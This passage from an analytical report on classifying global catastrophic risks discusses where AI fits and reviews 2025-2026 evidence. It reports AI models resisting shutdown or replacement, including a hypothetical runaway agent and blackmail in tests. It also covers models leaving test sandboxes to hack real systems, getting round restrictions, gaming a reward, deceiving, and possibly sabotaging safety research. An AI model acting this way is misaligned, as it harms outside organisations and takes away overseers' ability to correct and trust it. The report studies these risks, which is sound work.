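The best new evidence would come from testing the main assumptions about mirror bacteria. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has helped to design experiments that could do this without bringing anyone closer to making a mirror organism. Until someone runs them, a planner should list mirror bacteria as a hazard that does not yet exist, and mark their feasibility and ability to spread as untested.

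### When to draw the line

Zhu and the scientists who issued the warning agree more than it appears from their articles. Zhu supports a ban on creating organisms that could endanger health or the environment, but he objects to early limits on research that might lead to them. He proposes waiting for a checkpoint, when scientists first assemble an ordinary self-replicating cell from parts. He expects a mirror version to be so much harder to build that governments would still have time to act.

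Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) reject this kind of gradual approach in their RAND report, *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*. They expect few reliable warning signs and argue that containment could become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. Their argument is stronger than Zhu's on the final step, where a mistake might be irreversible, but weaker on the early steps, where the danger is still far off and a ban would have real drawbacks.

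The mirror ribosome lies between the two. Zhu, whose laboratory is trying to build one, expects it to speed up drug discovery, while some scientists think nobody should build one. Fady would also prefer that nobody did, but could accept its use outside cells if nobody then put it into a living cell.

Most of the decisions so far concern the final step.

| Body | Position in 2025 or 2026 | Force |
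| --- | --- | --- |
| Signatories at the 2025 Asilomar biotechnology conference | Do not create mirror life unless research convincingly rules out severe risks | Voluntary |
| UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee | A precautionary global moratorium | Recommendation |
| Several US research funders | No money for creating mirror life | Their own grants |
| UK Research and Innovation | Mirror biology added to its guidance on research that people could misuse | Guidance |
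| US government | No federal money for creating mirror organisms | Federally funded research |

International bodies have mostly called for more discussion. *Mirror Life*, from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, recommends a global forum to agree on clear limits. The Carnegie Endowment's Mirror Life Policy Working Group is preparing recommendations under four co-chairs, one of whom heads an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. This matters because Kalra and colleagues consider cooperation with China essential.

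Counting the institutions involved overstates how much independent evidence there is, because most of them rely on the same 2024 analysis. Its authors organise meetings through the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which also supports the Carnegie group's secretariat and requested the workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026).

The American ban is nevertheless a clear change from 2019, when the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million to a group that aimed to design and build mirror cells. The 2026 policy bars federal funding for creating them, in a footnote to its definition of dangerous research. Rules based on a list of known pathogens would have missed mirror bacteria, which don't exist yet, but a rule based on what a laboratory might create can cover them.

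## Choosing where AI goes in the classification

Officials agree that an engineered pathogen infects living things, however they classify it, but they don't agree on what AI does. AI could help someone start a catastrophe, start one by itself, or leave societies less able to cope with one. The main reports even disagree about whether AI is a hazard. *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), a primer from the American security think tank CNAS, warns that such confusion could make it harder for policymakers to see what is distinctive about the threats from AI.

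Three invented cases help to compare the options:

- In the attacker case, a small group uses an AI model to design a contagious virus and to find mistakes in its laboratory work.
- In the runaway agent case, a company tells an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, to keep its computer services running. The agent copies itself to servers outside the company and keeps working after staff try to switch it off.
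- In the unchecked institutions case, grain traders, banks and hospitals spend ten years handing decisions to AI systems whose reasoning nobody can check. The people who used to make those decisions retire, and nobody replaces them.

### A hazard with its own entry

*Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a RAND report that US law required, has a chapter on AI, as it does on nuclear war, pandemics and the three other threats it covers. Willis and colleagues say AI differs from the rest because it "has no inherent kinetic or physical effect", whereas an asteroid hits the Earth and a pandemic makes people ill. They compare AI to fuel poured on a fire, because it mostly amplifies risks that come from human decisions.

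A malicious person could use AI to bring about a catastrophe, as in the attacker case. AI could also influence critical systems in ways that conflict with human goals, often because its developers rewarded a measurable stand-in for what they wanted. In a 2017 experiment, researchers rewarded a robot hand whenever a human observer thought it had grabbed a ball. The hand learned to hover between the ball and the camera so that it only appeared to grab the ball.

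Willis and colleagues reach a different judgement for each kind of harm.

| Kind of harm | How AI could contribute | Judgement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear war | A system wrongly reports an attack, or a government trusts its AI to find all of an enemy's weapons and strikes first | A false report that misleads a leader is much likelier than AI setting off a weapon by itself |
| Pandemics | AI supplies designs and instructions for a pathogen | Knowledge is not enough, because an attacker still has to make the pathogen |
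| Environmental damage | AI maximises farming or mining and ignores the damage | About as likely as people causing a global environmental catastrophe themselves |
| Failure of economic, social and infrastructure systems | Software makes errors too fast for people to correct | Depends on how weak and connected the systems are, more than on new AI abilities |
| Loss of human power to AI | A highly capable system takes resources and control | No compelling evidence that it could happen within 30 years; unknowable over 100 years |

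They found too little evidence to conclude that AI would worsen the existing risks enough to cause a global catastrophe within 30 years. They also call the likelihood of an AI catastrophe deeply uncertain, meaning that analysts do not know, or cannot agree on, which models to use, what probabilities to assign or how to value the outcomes. They had little data and almost no rigorous modelling, so their verdict mostly reflects the state of research in 2024. It doesn't show that the risk is low, and AI systems have become far more capable since then.

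The main advantage of a separate entry is that somebody has to assess AI, which nobody using the UN list has to do. The main disadvantage is that a single entry for AI separates the attacker case, in which someone uses AI to start a pandemic, from the plans that would help. People would need the same vaccines and hospital beds as in any other pandemic. But in the RAND table of ways to reduce each risk, the response and recovery options for pandemics include developing medicines faster, while the same cell for AI reads "not applicable" because the pathways and outcomes are too uncertain.

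Willis and colleagues also split AI in their chart of the quality of evidence for each risk. One mark is for AI's effects on existing risks, and the other is for "unaligned artificial general intelligence", a system that can do most mental tasks as well as people but does not share their goals.

AI has no physical effect of its own, but this does not disqualify it as a hazard, because the UN definition does not require a collision or an explosion. The UN has hazard profiles for malware, which also has no physical effect of its own, and for international armed conflict, which kills people through weapons, some of which have separate entries.

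### A driver of other hazards

Stauffer and colleagues mainly treat AI as a risk driver, a process that changes the likelihood or severity of other hazards, or exposure and vulnerability to them. They reason that AI, as a general-purpose technology, could affect many sectors at once. For example, misuse of AI in biotechnology could produce deadlier pathogens, and automated decisions could worsen a conflict between states.

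This works well for the attacker case. The virus causes the deaths, and health ministries and laboratory regulators already deal with engineered pandemics. The attackers use AI for the uncertain step, which is making a pathogen deadly and contagious enough. A planner who records that step knows what to watch. The note "AI could make this worse" is less useful because it could apply to almost every hazard on the list.

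The entry should also indicate whether AI raises or lowers each risk. Willis and colleagues expect that AI could help people detect pandemics and asteroids, so it may lower some risks while raising others.

Stauffer and colleagues are less clear about what AI could do by itself. They call it a risk driver, a transformative process and, in one sentence, a transformative hazard. They also write that it poses an existential risk "in and of itself". Something that was only a risk driver could not do that, because a driver acts by making other hazards worse.

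The contradiction arises because they use one label for two things. Most of their examples concern people who worsen an existing danger by using AI or relying on it. But they also describe future systems that might improve themselves, try to preserve themselves and pursue goals that people cannot see. The runaway agent is a small example of such a system, and it has no obvious place among their ten hazards.

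Labeling AI a driver would leave no official responsible for stopping a runaway system. The label is defensible, because such a system would need a means of killing people, such as a pathogen or a failed power grid, and those are already on the list. But officials would then guard the laboratories, grids and weapons separately, even though one system might try to use all three. International armed conflict has its own entry for much the same reason. Weapons kill people in a war, but governments can also prevent the war itself.

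### A weakness in the systems people depend on

The argument that a weak enough society could turn a moderate hazard into an existential risk comes from Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, a chapter that first appeared as a paper in 2018. Their full formula also includes exposure:

existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

Liu and colleagues use "exposure" to mean the point where the hazard meets the vulnerability, which differs slightly from the UN meaning. In their earthquake example, fragile buildings are the vulnerability, and standing in an earthquake zone is the exposure. The hazard can be minor but not absent, because they accept that some outside event has to start the collapse.

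Kemp and colleagues use the term latent risk for a danger that stays dormant until conditions change. This category suits the unchecked institutions. Nothing might go wrong for years, until a war cuts several trade routes. The AI systems could then respond badly to conditions unlike any in their training, when nobody remembers how to run the business without them.

A vulnerability, such as the missing staff, exists before a shock starts, while amplification makes the shock grow afterwards. For example, the AI systems of many grain traders would amplify a shortage if they all responded by buying at once and drove up the price. Something similar happened in Spain when thousands of solar installations disconnected together. Training people to do the work by hand reduces the vulnerability, while an automatic pause in trading interrupts the amplification.

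Willis and colleagues describe a small precedent from 2012, when the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in one day because of a fault in its new software. That loss fell on one firm. A worse case would need many firms to rely on the same or similar systems.

AI can also strengthen some of a society's defences while weakening others. Liu and colleagues give the example of AI surveillance that catches people trying to engineer a pandemic. The same tools could help a totalitarian government choose whom to repress, or upset deterrence by revealing the position of another country's nuclear weapons. They also suggest that unemployment, cyberattacks and propaganda could together make people so distrustful that governments stop cooperating, even on dangers unrelated to AI.

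But their framework does not settle where AI belongs. They mention it as a hazard, list it among exposures next to nuclear power, and include "misaligned, 'apocalyptic' AI" among vulnerabilities that people maintain on purpose. The last is odd, because developers generally try to avoid misalignment. AI probably does belong under all three headings in different cases, but the tables give a planner no way to choose between them.

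### Sudden or gradual harm

Whether AI counts as a hazard or a vulnerability depends partly on how fast an AI catastrophe would happen. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts two views. On the decisive view, a highly capable AI system causes one overwhelming event. The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event", which excludes a series of bad events that add up. On the accumulative view, smaller harms that people usually call ethical or social problems build up until they pass a critical threshold.

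Benjamin Boudreaux, who co-wrote the RAND assessment, holds something like the accumulative view. At a RAND event in early 2024, he said that AI might be a slow-moving catastrophe, like climate change, that weakens the institutions and agency people need to live meaningful lives.

Slow harm gives people time to notice and correct it, which is the main reason to doubt that it would end in catastrophe. But it may also weaken the means of correcting it, such as courts, elections, journalism and skilled staff. The accumulative view is therefore most plausible where someone can show that one harm makes the next harder to repair. A list of unrelated harms is not enough to establish it, however serious each one is.

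Gradual harm also fits badly with a threshold of 820 million deaths within a few decades. Boudreaux describes a loss of agency, and people could lose most of their influence over the future without anyone dying. If the unchecked institutions later made a famine worse, an analyst could count the deaths under the famine but would need to record the lasting loss of control separately.

### A field with its own taxonomy

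A fourth option is to treat AI as a whole field and classify the risks inside it. In 2018 Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger sorted several dozen AI catastrophe scenarios by how advanced the AI would be, from systems that cannot yet improve themselves to one that has already taken over the world. Their scheme is hard to use because a planner has to know how capable a system is before classifying its risks.

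Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) based *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* on a literature review. They gathered 1,781 documents, selected 86 papers and identified 13 categories of systemic risk and 50 contributing sources. The categories range from environmental harm and discrimination to loss of control. The sources include gaps in knowledge and difficulty in recognising harm.

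The taxonomy usefully separates kinds of harm from their causes, since one cause can lead to several harms. But its 13 categories of harm and 50 sources allow up to 650 pairs, and it does not identify which matter most. A review like this also reflects what academics have chosen to write about.

Uuk and colleagues follow the EU AI Act and include large-scale threats to whole societies or economies, a much lower threshold than global catastrophe. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) divides the risks in the same law into four categories, one of which is bias and discrimination.

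Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, focuses more closely on catastrophe. He examines six risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; sudden loss of control; gradual loss of control; environmental risk; and geopolitical risk. He describes each by seven properties, including intent and reach, and traces how the hazard leads to harm. His method is close to the test for other technological hazards, and it treats a runaway agent and a slow transfer of power as separate risks.

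The International AI Safety Report, a review of the science chaired by Yoshua Bengio and backed by a large group of governments, has the simplest scheme. It divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The attacker, the runaway agent and the unchecked institutions fit these categories almost perfectly.

However, a taxonomy of AI risks alone cannot be used to compare AI with other hazards. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer questions, see how the others answered and then answer again. The experts judged each of 24 AI risks more than 5% likely to cause catastrophic outcomes. Because the study covers only AI, a government cannot use its results to decide whether reducing any of these risks should be funded ahead of preventing nuclear war.

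The list also mixes causes with effects. MIT Sloan's summary of the study includes competitive dynamics, the centralisation of power, and AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks among the risks. Competition between companies or countries is one reason someone might build such weapons, so competition and weapons are partly the same risk at different stages.

### Sorting by outcome

All four options start from what AI is or does. In 2002, Bostrom, who co-edited *Global Catastrophic Risks*, instead defined an existential risk by its result, which is either the destruction of intelligent life that began on Earth or a permanent and drastic loss of its potential. He and Ćirković later arranged risks on a grid by scope (how many people they affect) and intensity (how badly). Torres (2015) explains in *A New Typology of Risks* that existential risks are those with "transgenerational" scope and "terminal"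 intensity.

Bostrom's 2013 version has four bad outcomes. Humanity could die out, stop developing for good, develop into something deeply and permanently flawed, or reach a good state and then ruin it. AI could contribute to any of these, so in a scheme like this it is one cause among many.

Sorting by outcome handles nonlethal catastrophes better than the other options do. If AI systems took permanent control without killing anyone, the event would not meet any threshold based on deaths, but it would clearly count as a permanent loss of human potential.

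Liu and colleagues object that Bostrom's grid puts very different risks in the same box and gives little guidance on telling them apart. A nuclear war and a runaway AI system could both end in extinction, but governments would prevent them in completely different ways. Officials also have to act before they know the outcome. Stauffer and colleagues make a similar argument for studying how hazards escalate. Outcome is therefore more useful as a column in the list than as a way to organise it.

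| Way of sorting | Attacker | Runaway agent | Unchecked institutions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Own entry, as in Willis and colleagues | AI, away from the plans for pandemics | AI | AI |
| Driver, as in Stauffer and colleagues | Deadly pandemics, made worse by AI | No clear entry until it damages something on the list | A remark under many hazards |
| Hazard, vulnerability and exposure, as in Liu and colleagues | The virus is the hazard; weak controls are the vulnerability | Any of the three | Vulnerability |
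| AI taxonomy, as in the International AI Safety Report | Malicious use | Malfunction | Systemic risk |
| Outcome, as in Bostrom | Depends on the death toll | Depends on what the agent does | Counts only if people can never regain control |

Only the AI taxonomy gives each case one clear place, and it can do so only because it leaves out every other hazard.

### Where the 2026 reports put AI

The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks report 2026* lists the military use of AI alongside climate change, biodiversity collapse and weapons of mass destruction. This narrow entry is specific enough for defence ministries and arms control negotiators to act on, but none of the three cases fits it because none involves armed forces.

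In the foundation's chapter *AI in military decision-making*, Garcia (2025) warns that AI speeds up military operations and raises the risk of miscalculation and unintended escalation. It could also weaken a country's confidence that it could strike back after a nuclear attack. Most of this describes AI as a driver of war, even though the foundation lists military AI as a separate risk. A nuclear war that began with an AI error could be classified under either military AI or weapons of mass destruction.

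Two American organisations instead divide AI risk into separate hazards. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, another RAND report, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) give three examples of catastrophic harm: cyberattacks, bioweapon misuse and loss of human control. The first two are existing hazards that AI makes worse, while the third is a hazard in its own right. They treat loss of control as an ordinary policy concern only two years after Willis and colleagues found no compelling evidence for an AI takeover within 30 years.

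The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026), a framework for US policymakers, also separates risks that AI worsens from new ones that it creates. The organisation's *Converging Risks* (2026) breaks risk into threat, vulnerability and consequence, and discusses AI both as a source of threats and as a "threat actor", the security term for a person or group that might do harm.

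These reports suggest that people who have to write policy find a single category for AI too coarse. They don't prove that splitting AI up is correct, and they may not be independent, since some of their authors probably read each other's work.

### A rule that allows more than one entry

A planner can combine the options by asking how each chain of events starts:

1. Write out the chain and mark every link that AI changes.
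2. If it starts with AI systems that act outside human direction and that people cannot readily stop, file it under a separate hazard called loss of control, whatever means the systems might use to do harm.
3. If people or nature could start much the same chain without AI, use the existing entry and record AI there as a driver, next to the link it changes.
4. If AI only makes a critical system less able to withstand or recover from another shock, record it as a vulnerability of that system.

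When more than one of these applies, the main entry is the one for the start of the chain of events. It includes any estimate of deaths, and the other entries refer to it.

An attacker who makes a pathogen with AI's help goes under engineered pandemics, with AI listed as a driver of that step. A false warning from a military AI system goes under nuclear war, because older warning systems have also given false alarms. A runaway agent goes under loss of control. If the agent attacked a power grid, the infrastructure entry would refer to that case.

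Institutions that let AI make decisions without checking them should first be classified as a vulnerability of food supply, finance and health care. They should also be listed under gradual loss of control once people could no longer resume making those decisions even if they wanted to. A rough test is whether a hospital or a grain trader could manage for a month with its AI systems switched off. The answer will probably differ between places for a long time, so planners have to keep checking.

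Giving loss of control an entry means that someone has to test whether it could kill a tenth of humanity and mark which steps in the argument are weak, as with mirror bacteria. Including it doesn't assume that it would pass the test.

Double counting and catch-all entries are both fairly easy to spot. If preventing everything under one entry would also prevent everything under another, the planner has counted the same risk twice. Separate death tolls for engineered pandemics and for AI misuse in biology would have this problem. If no office could write a response plan that covers a whole entry, the entry is a catch-all, and the planner should split it. The "not applicable" in the RAND table is a sign of a catch-all.

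A missing entry is harder to see, and the best way to find one is to try classifying concrete cases, including some that have not happened yet. The list has a gap if a failed AI controller fits only under "blackout", or if a runaway agent can't be recorded until it damages something.

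## Checking the choice against what AI systems have done

A planner who lists AI as a driver of other hazards, and loss of control as a separate hazard, assumes that AI makes a real difference to those other hazards and that AI systems can act outside human direction in practice. Either assumption could be wrong. Events in 2025 and 2026 give some evidence on both, mostly from cyberattacks and developers' tests of their own models.

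### Software flaws and the PHP emergency

On 21 October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two flaws that could let an attacker take control of a web server without a password. Sabin (2026) reports in *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* that governments from the United States to Japan told companies to install the fixes or consider taking their sites down. Hundreds of sites went offline that day.

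Both flaws were decades old. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) describes how they were found. An outside audit had pointed to one in 2024, but the PHP team knew of no way to use it to run code on a server and could not agree on a fix, so the work stalled. In 2026 researchers examined PHP with tools from the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI. On 11 August a researcher at the security company Calif reported both flaws, and the team made fixing them its top priority. OpenAI and two security companies found the same flaws in their own audits.

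The flaw from 2024 was already known, and the new reviews mainly showed how dangerous it was. That helped the defenders, but if several groups of defenders could find the same flaws within months, attackers with similar tools could too. According to a statement quoted in *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026), Amazon's decoy servers recorded an attempted attack on 17 October, four days before the announcement. Nobody knows how that attacker learned of the flaws.

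Many attempts followed, but few are known to have succeeded. By 26 October a laboratory in Delft had recorded more than 50,000 malicious requests from over 600 addresses in 70 countries, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. A researcher at the AI company Perplexity confirmed 35 break-ins, all on a decoy he had set up to make the attack easy. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, withdrew its statement that attackers had used the flaws against a European government agency.

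The most serious known case is a campaign that the security company Dream attributes to Chinese hackers. Greig (2026), in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*, reports that the attackers started with about 19,000 firewalls visible on the internet, cut the list to 240 targets and broke into 24. On 22 of these, they only left themselves a way back in. The other two appeared to belong to an organisation affiliated with the US government, and the attackers also stole credentials from those. They had installed Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, and also used two Chinese AI models, but this doesn't show how much the AI helped.

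In November 2025, Anthropic said that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code to try to break into about 30 organisations, and that the AI had done 80–90% of the work. Only a few of the attempts succeeded.

Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the security industry overreacted to the PHP flaws. The known harm is small, but that may be partly because people rushed to install fixes, so it doesn't settle the question. Attackers also had to adapt their methods to each kind of target, which slowed them down. But one security company says it has a private method that works on ordinary servers, and Cisco's researchers estimate that about half of the vulnerable systems may never get the fix.

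The entry for a worldwide software attack still reads "no known route" because nothing AI has done here provides the missing step to a global catastrophe. The PHP flaws affected websites almost everywhere, but the damage would not have taken long to repair, since technicians can usually wipe and rebuild a hijacked web server. AI belongs in that entry as a driver, next to the step of finding and proving flaws, where it helps both attackers and defenders.

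### What controlled trials show about biology

For engineered pandemics, the uncertain step is whether anyone could make a pathogen that is deadly and contagious enough. The best evidence on AI's contribution comes from trials comparing people who have an AI model with people who have only the internet. OpenAI published one in 2024 that included experts, and Anthropic ran a smaller one in 2025 before releasing Claude Opus 4. Results from two larger studies came out in 2026. In one, researchers at Scale AI, a data company, and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, tested novices on computer-based problems. In the other, the research organisation Active Site tested novices in a laboratory.

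| Trial | Participants | Task | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 50 biology experts and 50 students | Written answers | With GPT-4, accuracy rose by 0.88 points out of 10 for experts and 0.25 for students; neither gain was statistically significant |
| Anthropic | Groups of 8 to 10 people | A written plan, over up to two days | Average score of 63% with Claude Opus 4 and 25% without |
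| Scale AI and SecureBio | Novices | Biology problems on a computer | 4.2 times as accurate with AI |
| Active Site | 153 novices | Eight weeks of laboratory work | 4 of 77 completed the core tasks with AI, and 5 of 76 without |

The gains on paper were large by 2025, but they did not clearly carry over to the laboratory. This fits Willis and colleagues' view that knowledge alone is not enough.

The laboratory result is less reassuring than it looks, because so few people finished that the trial could have missed a considerable effect. When the researchers pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have slightly hindered participants or more than doubled their success rate. The participants also used models from mid-2025, which are well behind today's.

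There is less evidence on experts, although a trained biologist may be more dangerous than a novice because they can already do the laboratory work. OpenAI's trial used a model that is now very old. In 2025, SecureBio and its partners gave virologists difficult practical questions from their own specialities. The virologists averaged 22% with internet access, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 44% on the full test. So AI could probably have advised even specialists, but the test didn't measure what they would have achieved with the advice.

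A planner should keep AI in the entry for engineered pandemics, as a driver of the step from intention to working pathogen. The note beside it should record that trials have observed an effect on planning, but that an effect on laboratory work is unproven. It should also include the date of the models tested, because a trial of 2025 models may be a poor guide to 2027 models.

### Language models in simulated wars

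No one is known to have started a war on the advice of an AI system, so the evidence comes from games. In a study published in February 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of nuclear-armed states in 21 simulated crises. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and intended for battlefields, in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear attacks were rare, but no model ever chose to surrender or concede fully.

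Games like this are weak evidence of what would happen in a real crisis. The models picked moves from a menu they were given, and no lives were at stake. Humans also escalate in war games, and Payne did not have human leaders play the same games for comparison.

A 2024 study led from Stanford compared 214 national security experts with simulated teams of language models in a crisis scenario between the United States and China. The two groups broadly agreed on strategy but differed over particular actions, and the models' choices depended on which model the researchers used and how they instructed it. This dependence may be the more useful finding for a defence ministry, because a model whose caution varies with the wording of a request is a poor adviser to rely on when there are only minutes to decide.

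The United States, Britain and France said in 2022 that humans would keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the same principle for the United States and China. Russia has made no equivalent public pledge. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, with the United States and Russia voting against. None of these is a treaty with inspections. The Global Challenges Foundation describes an arms race in autonomous weapons, which no dedicated treaty covers.

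The promises also cover an AI system setting off a weapon by itself, which Willis and colleagues judged the less likely danger. A president who launches missiles because software has wrongly reported an attack is still in control of the decision. AI belongs in the entry for nuclear war next to warning and advice. The simulations are a reason to watch how AI affects warning and advice, but nobody has observed it changing either in a real nuclear crisis.

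### Agents that broke into real systems

The case for treating AI as a hazard in its own right became much stronger in the summer of 2026. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had exploited a previously unknown flaw to leave an isolated test environment, then got into the working systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* recounts this disclosure and reports on a review that Anthropic began in response.

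Anthropic checked about 141,000 test runs and found three incidents in which its Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. The models were doing a standard exercise in which they break into a practice target. The target should have been cut off from the internet, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the testing company Irregular had left the connection open, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

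The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes how one model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Another, Claude Opus 4.7, attacked a real company's website in four runs.

The first review missed a fourth incident, from January 2026. Staff found it in August while preparing records for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much wider search that followed. A first scan of about 481 million records picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Using one Claude model to check others is practical at this scale, but the checker might share their blind spots. The assessment also leaves out an incident that the UK's AI Security Institute reported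 from its own tests of Mythos 5.

The incidents affected Hugging Face and at least three other firms, and the European Commission is considering formal investigations (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The incidents were tiny compared with any threshold for a catastrophe, or even with an ordinary criminal hacking campaign. Anthropic nevertheless paused some training and security tests, as Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports, and OpenAI had also paused some work on its models.

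A second group of cases was less serious but closer to everyday use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) covers actions that Claude took on real websites, some run by US federal, state and local agencies. Claude ran commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form that it should have left alone, and got around restrictions on data and web access. Anthropic judged the effects minimal, briefed the White House and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

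One of those actions shows how a small error can reach outsiders. In July a Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The site marked the tip as spam. The police objected mainly that Anthropic took two months to detect and report it.

Testing also led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said it fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. The case shows that prevention can work when a company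 tests for the problem and accepts a delay, but also that such behaviour can still appear in a new model from a leading developer.

These incidents are near misses rather than loss of control as the classification defines it. The AI systems acted outside human direction, which is the first half of the definition, but people could still regain control because the models ran on computers that their developers could switch off.

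### How fast the models are improving

METR measures AI progress by "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reports that the time horizon on its mostly software-based tasks doubles about every 3.6 months. It was about one hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

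At that pace the horizon doubles about 3.3 times a year, which is roughly a tenfold increase. By the end of 2027 it would be around 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. The trend may not hold, and software tasks with checkable answers are easier for AI than work in a laboratory or a ministry. But a planner who reviews the list every five years would be comparing very different AI systems each time.

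### Scoring AI on the traits that explain escalation

Three of the characteristics Stauffer and colleagues listed matter most here. In the table, "observed" means the characteristic has appeared outside a test, and "only argued" means there is a plausible account of it but no case.

| Characteristic | AI as a driver of cyberattack | AI as a hazard in its own right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-propagation | Only argued: in the known PHP attacks, people chose the targets | Partly observed: models complete parts of the process in tests |
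| Global scope | Observed: the PHP flaws affected websites everywhere, and attempts came from 70 countries | Partly observed: models reached several organisations over the internet |
| Overwhelmed response | Partly observed: sites went offline and many systems may stay unfixed, but defenders prevented mass harm | Only argued: people found incidents late but could then deal with them |

The evidence on self-propagation comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models on the separate skills they would need to copy themselves, such as obtaining computing power. Leading models' success rate on these tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The tests are simplified, and completing each step separately is easier than carrying out the whole sequence on real systems against their owners' wishes.

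We would learn little about AI from the scores for engineered pandemics and nuclear war, because a virus spreads on its own whether or not AI helped design it, and smoke from burning cities would cool the planet whether a person or an AI gave the order to fire.

For AI on its own, none of the traits has been fully observed and two have been partly observed. This record is weaker than the one for pandemics, but, as with nuclear winter, the chain of events matters more than how many traits have been observed.

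### From a break-in to a global catastrophe

People who fear loss of control mostly have a sequence like this in mind:

| Step | Evidence so far |
| --- | --- |
| 1. A model takes serious actions that nobody authorised | Observed in the 2026 incidents |
| 2. People fail to notice for a long time | Partly observed: Anthropic found the January incident in August |
| 3. The model runs on machines that its developer does not control | Parts of it in tests |
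| 4. It keeps running for months while people try to stop it, and gains money, computing power or human helpers | Only argued |
| 5. It disables a critical system worldwide | Only argued |
| 6. About a tenth of humanity dies within a few decades | Only argued |

The usual explanation for such behavior is that nearly every goal is easier to achieve for a system that keeps running and has more resources, so a capable system might resist being switched off even if nobody designed it to. Artificial tests provide some evidence of this. In one that Anthropic published in June 2025, models from several developers blackmailed a fictional executive who planned to replace them. Claude Opus 4 did so in 96% of runs. The scenario left the models few other ways to avoid replacement, so the figure is weak evidence of how often they would do this in ordinary use.

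The fourth step is a large gap. The most capable models need many expensive chips in data centres whose owners can cut off a customer. A runaway system would have to buy or steal this computing power for months while hiding its use. A smaller model could run in more places but would be less able to outwit the people looking for it.

The fifth step has a different problem, because people who argue that loss of control is a hazard usually don't specify which critical system an AI system would damage. It could harm human health with a pathogen, but it would then need people or robots to do the laboratory work. It could also disrupt the electricity supply, or break the peace between nuclear powers by deceiving a government about an attack. Each of these routes has the same main weakness as the hazard it relies on. A much more capable AI system might overcome one of those weaknesses, or combine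 several attacks that would each fall short alone, but no experiment so far has shown an AI system doing either.

A second route avoids the escape. In a risk report on its Claude Mythos Preview model, Anthropic considers a model that uses its wide access inside an organisation to tamper with that organisation's systems or decisions. For example, it might alter the results of AI safety research. This would kill nobody directly, but harm would come later if the false results led people to trust more powerful models. This route skips the third step but still needs the last two. It becomes more plausible as developers hand more of their research to AI.

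*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., October 2025) covers the company's models in use in the summer of 2025. It rates the risk that misaligned actions by those models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic made this judgement about its own models, though METR reviewed it independently.

### Were these ordinary accidents?

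A sceptic can explain most of the 2026 incidents without appealing to AI escaping human control. In Anthropic's four cases, evaluators had asked the models to hack something, told them that they were in a simulation without internet access, and removed the usual safeguards. The models did what someone in their position would be expected to do. The Next Web stresses that no model had decided to break out. On this reading, a badly configured network caused the incidents, ordinary computer security is the remedy, and the incidents did less harm than human hackers do every week.

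The low rate of incidents also seems to support the sceptic. The fairest guide to that rate is the original three incidents in about 141,000 runs, or one in 47,000, though this is rough because one incident can cover several runs. Four incidents in 481 million records gives a much lower rate, one in 120 million, but most of those records come from runs in which the model may have had no way to reach the internet.

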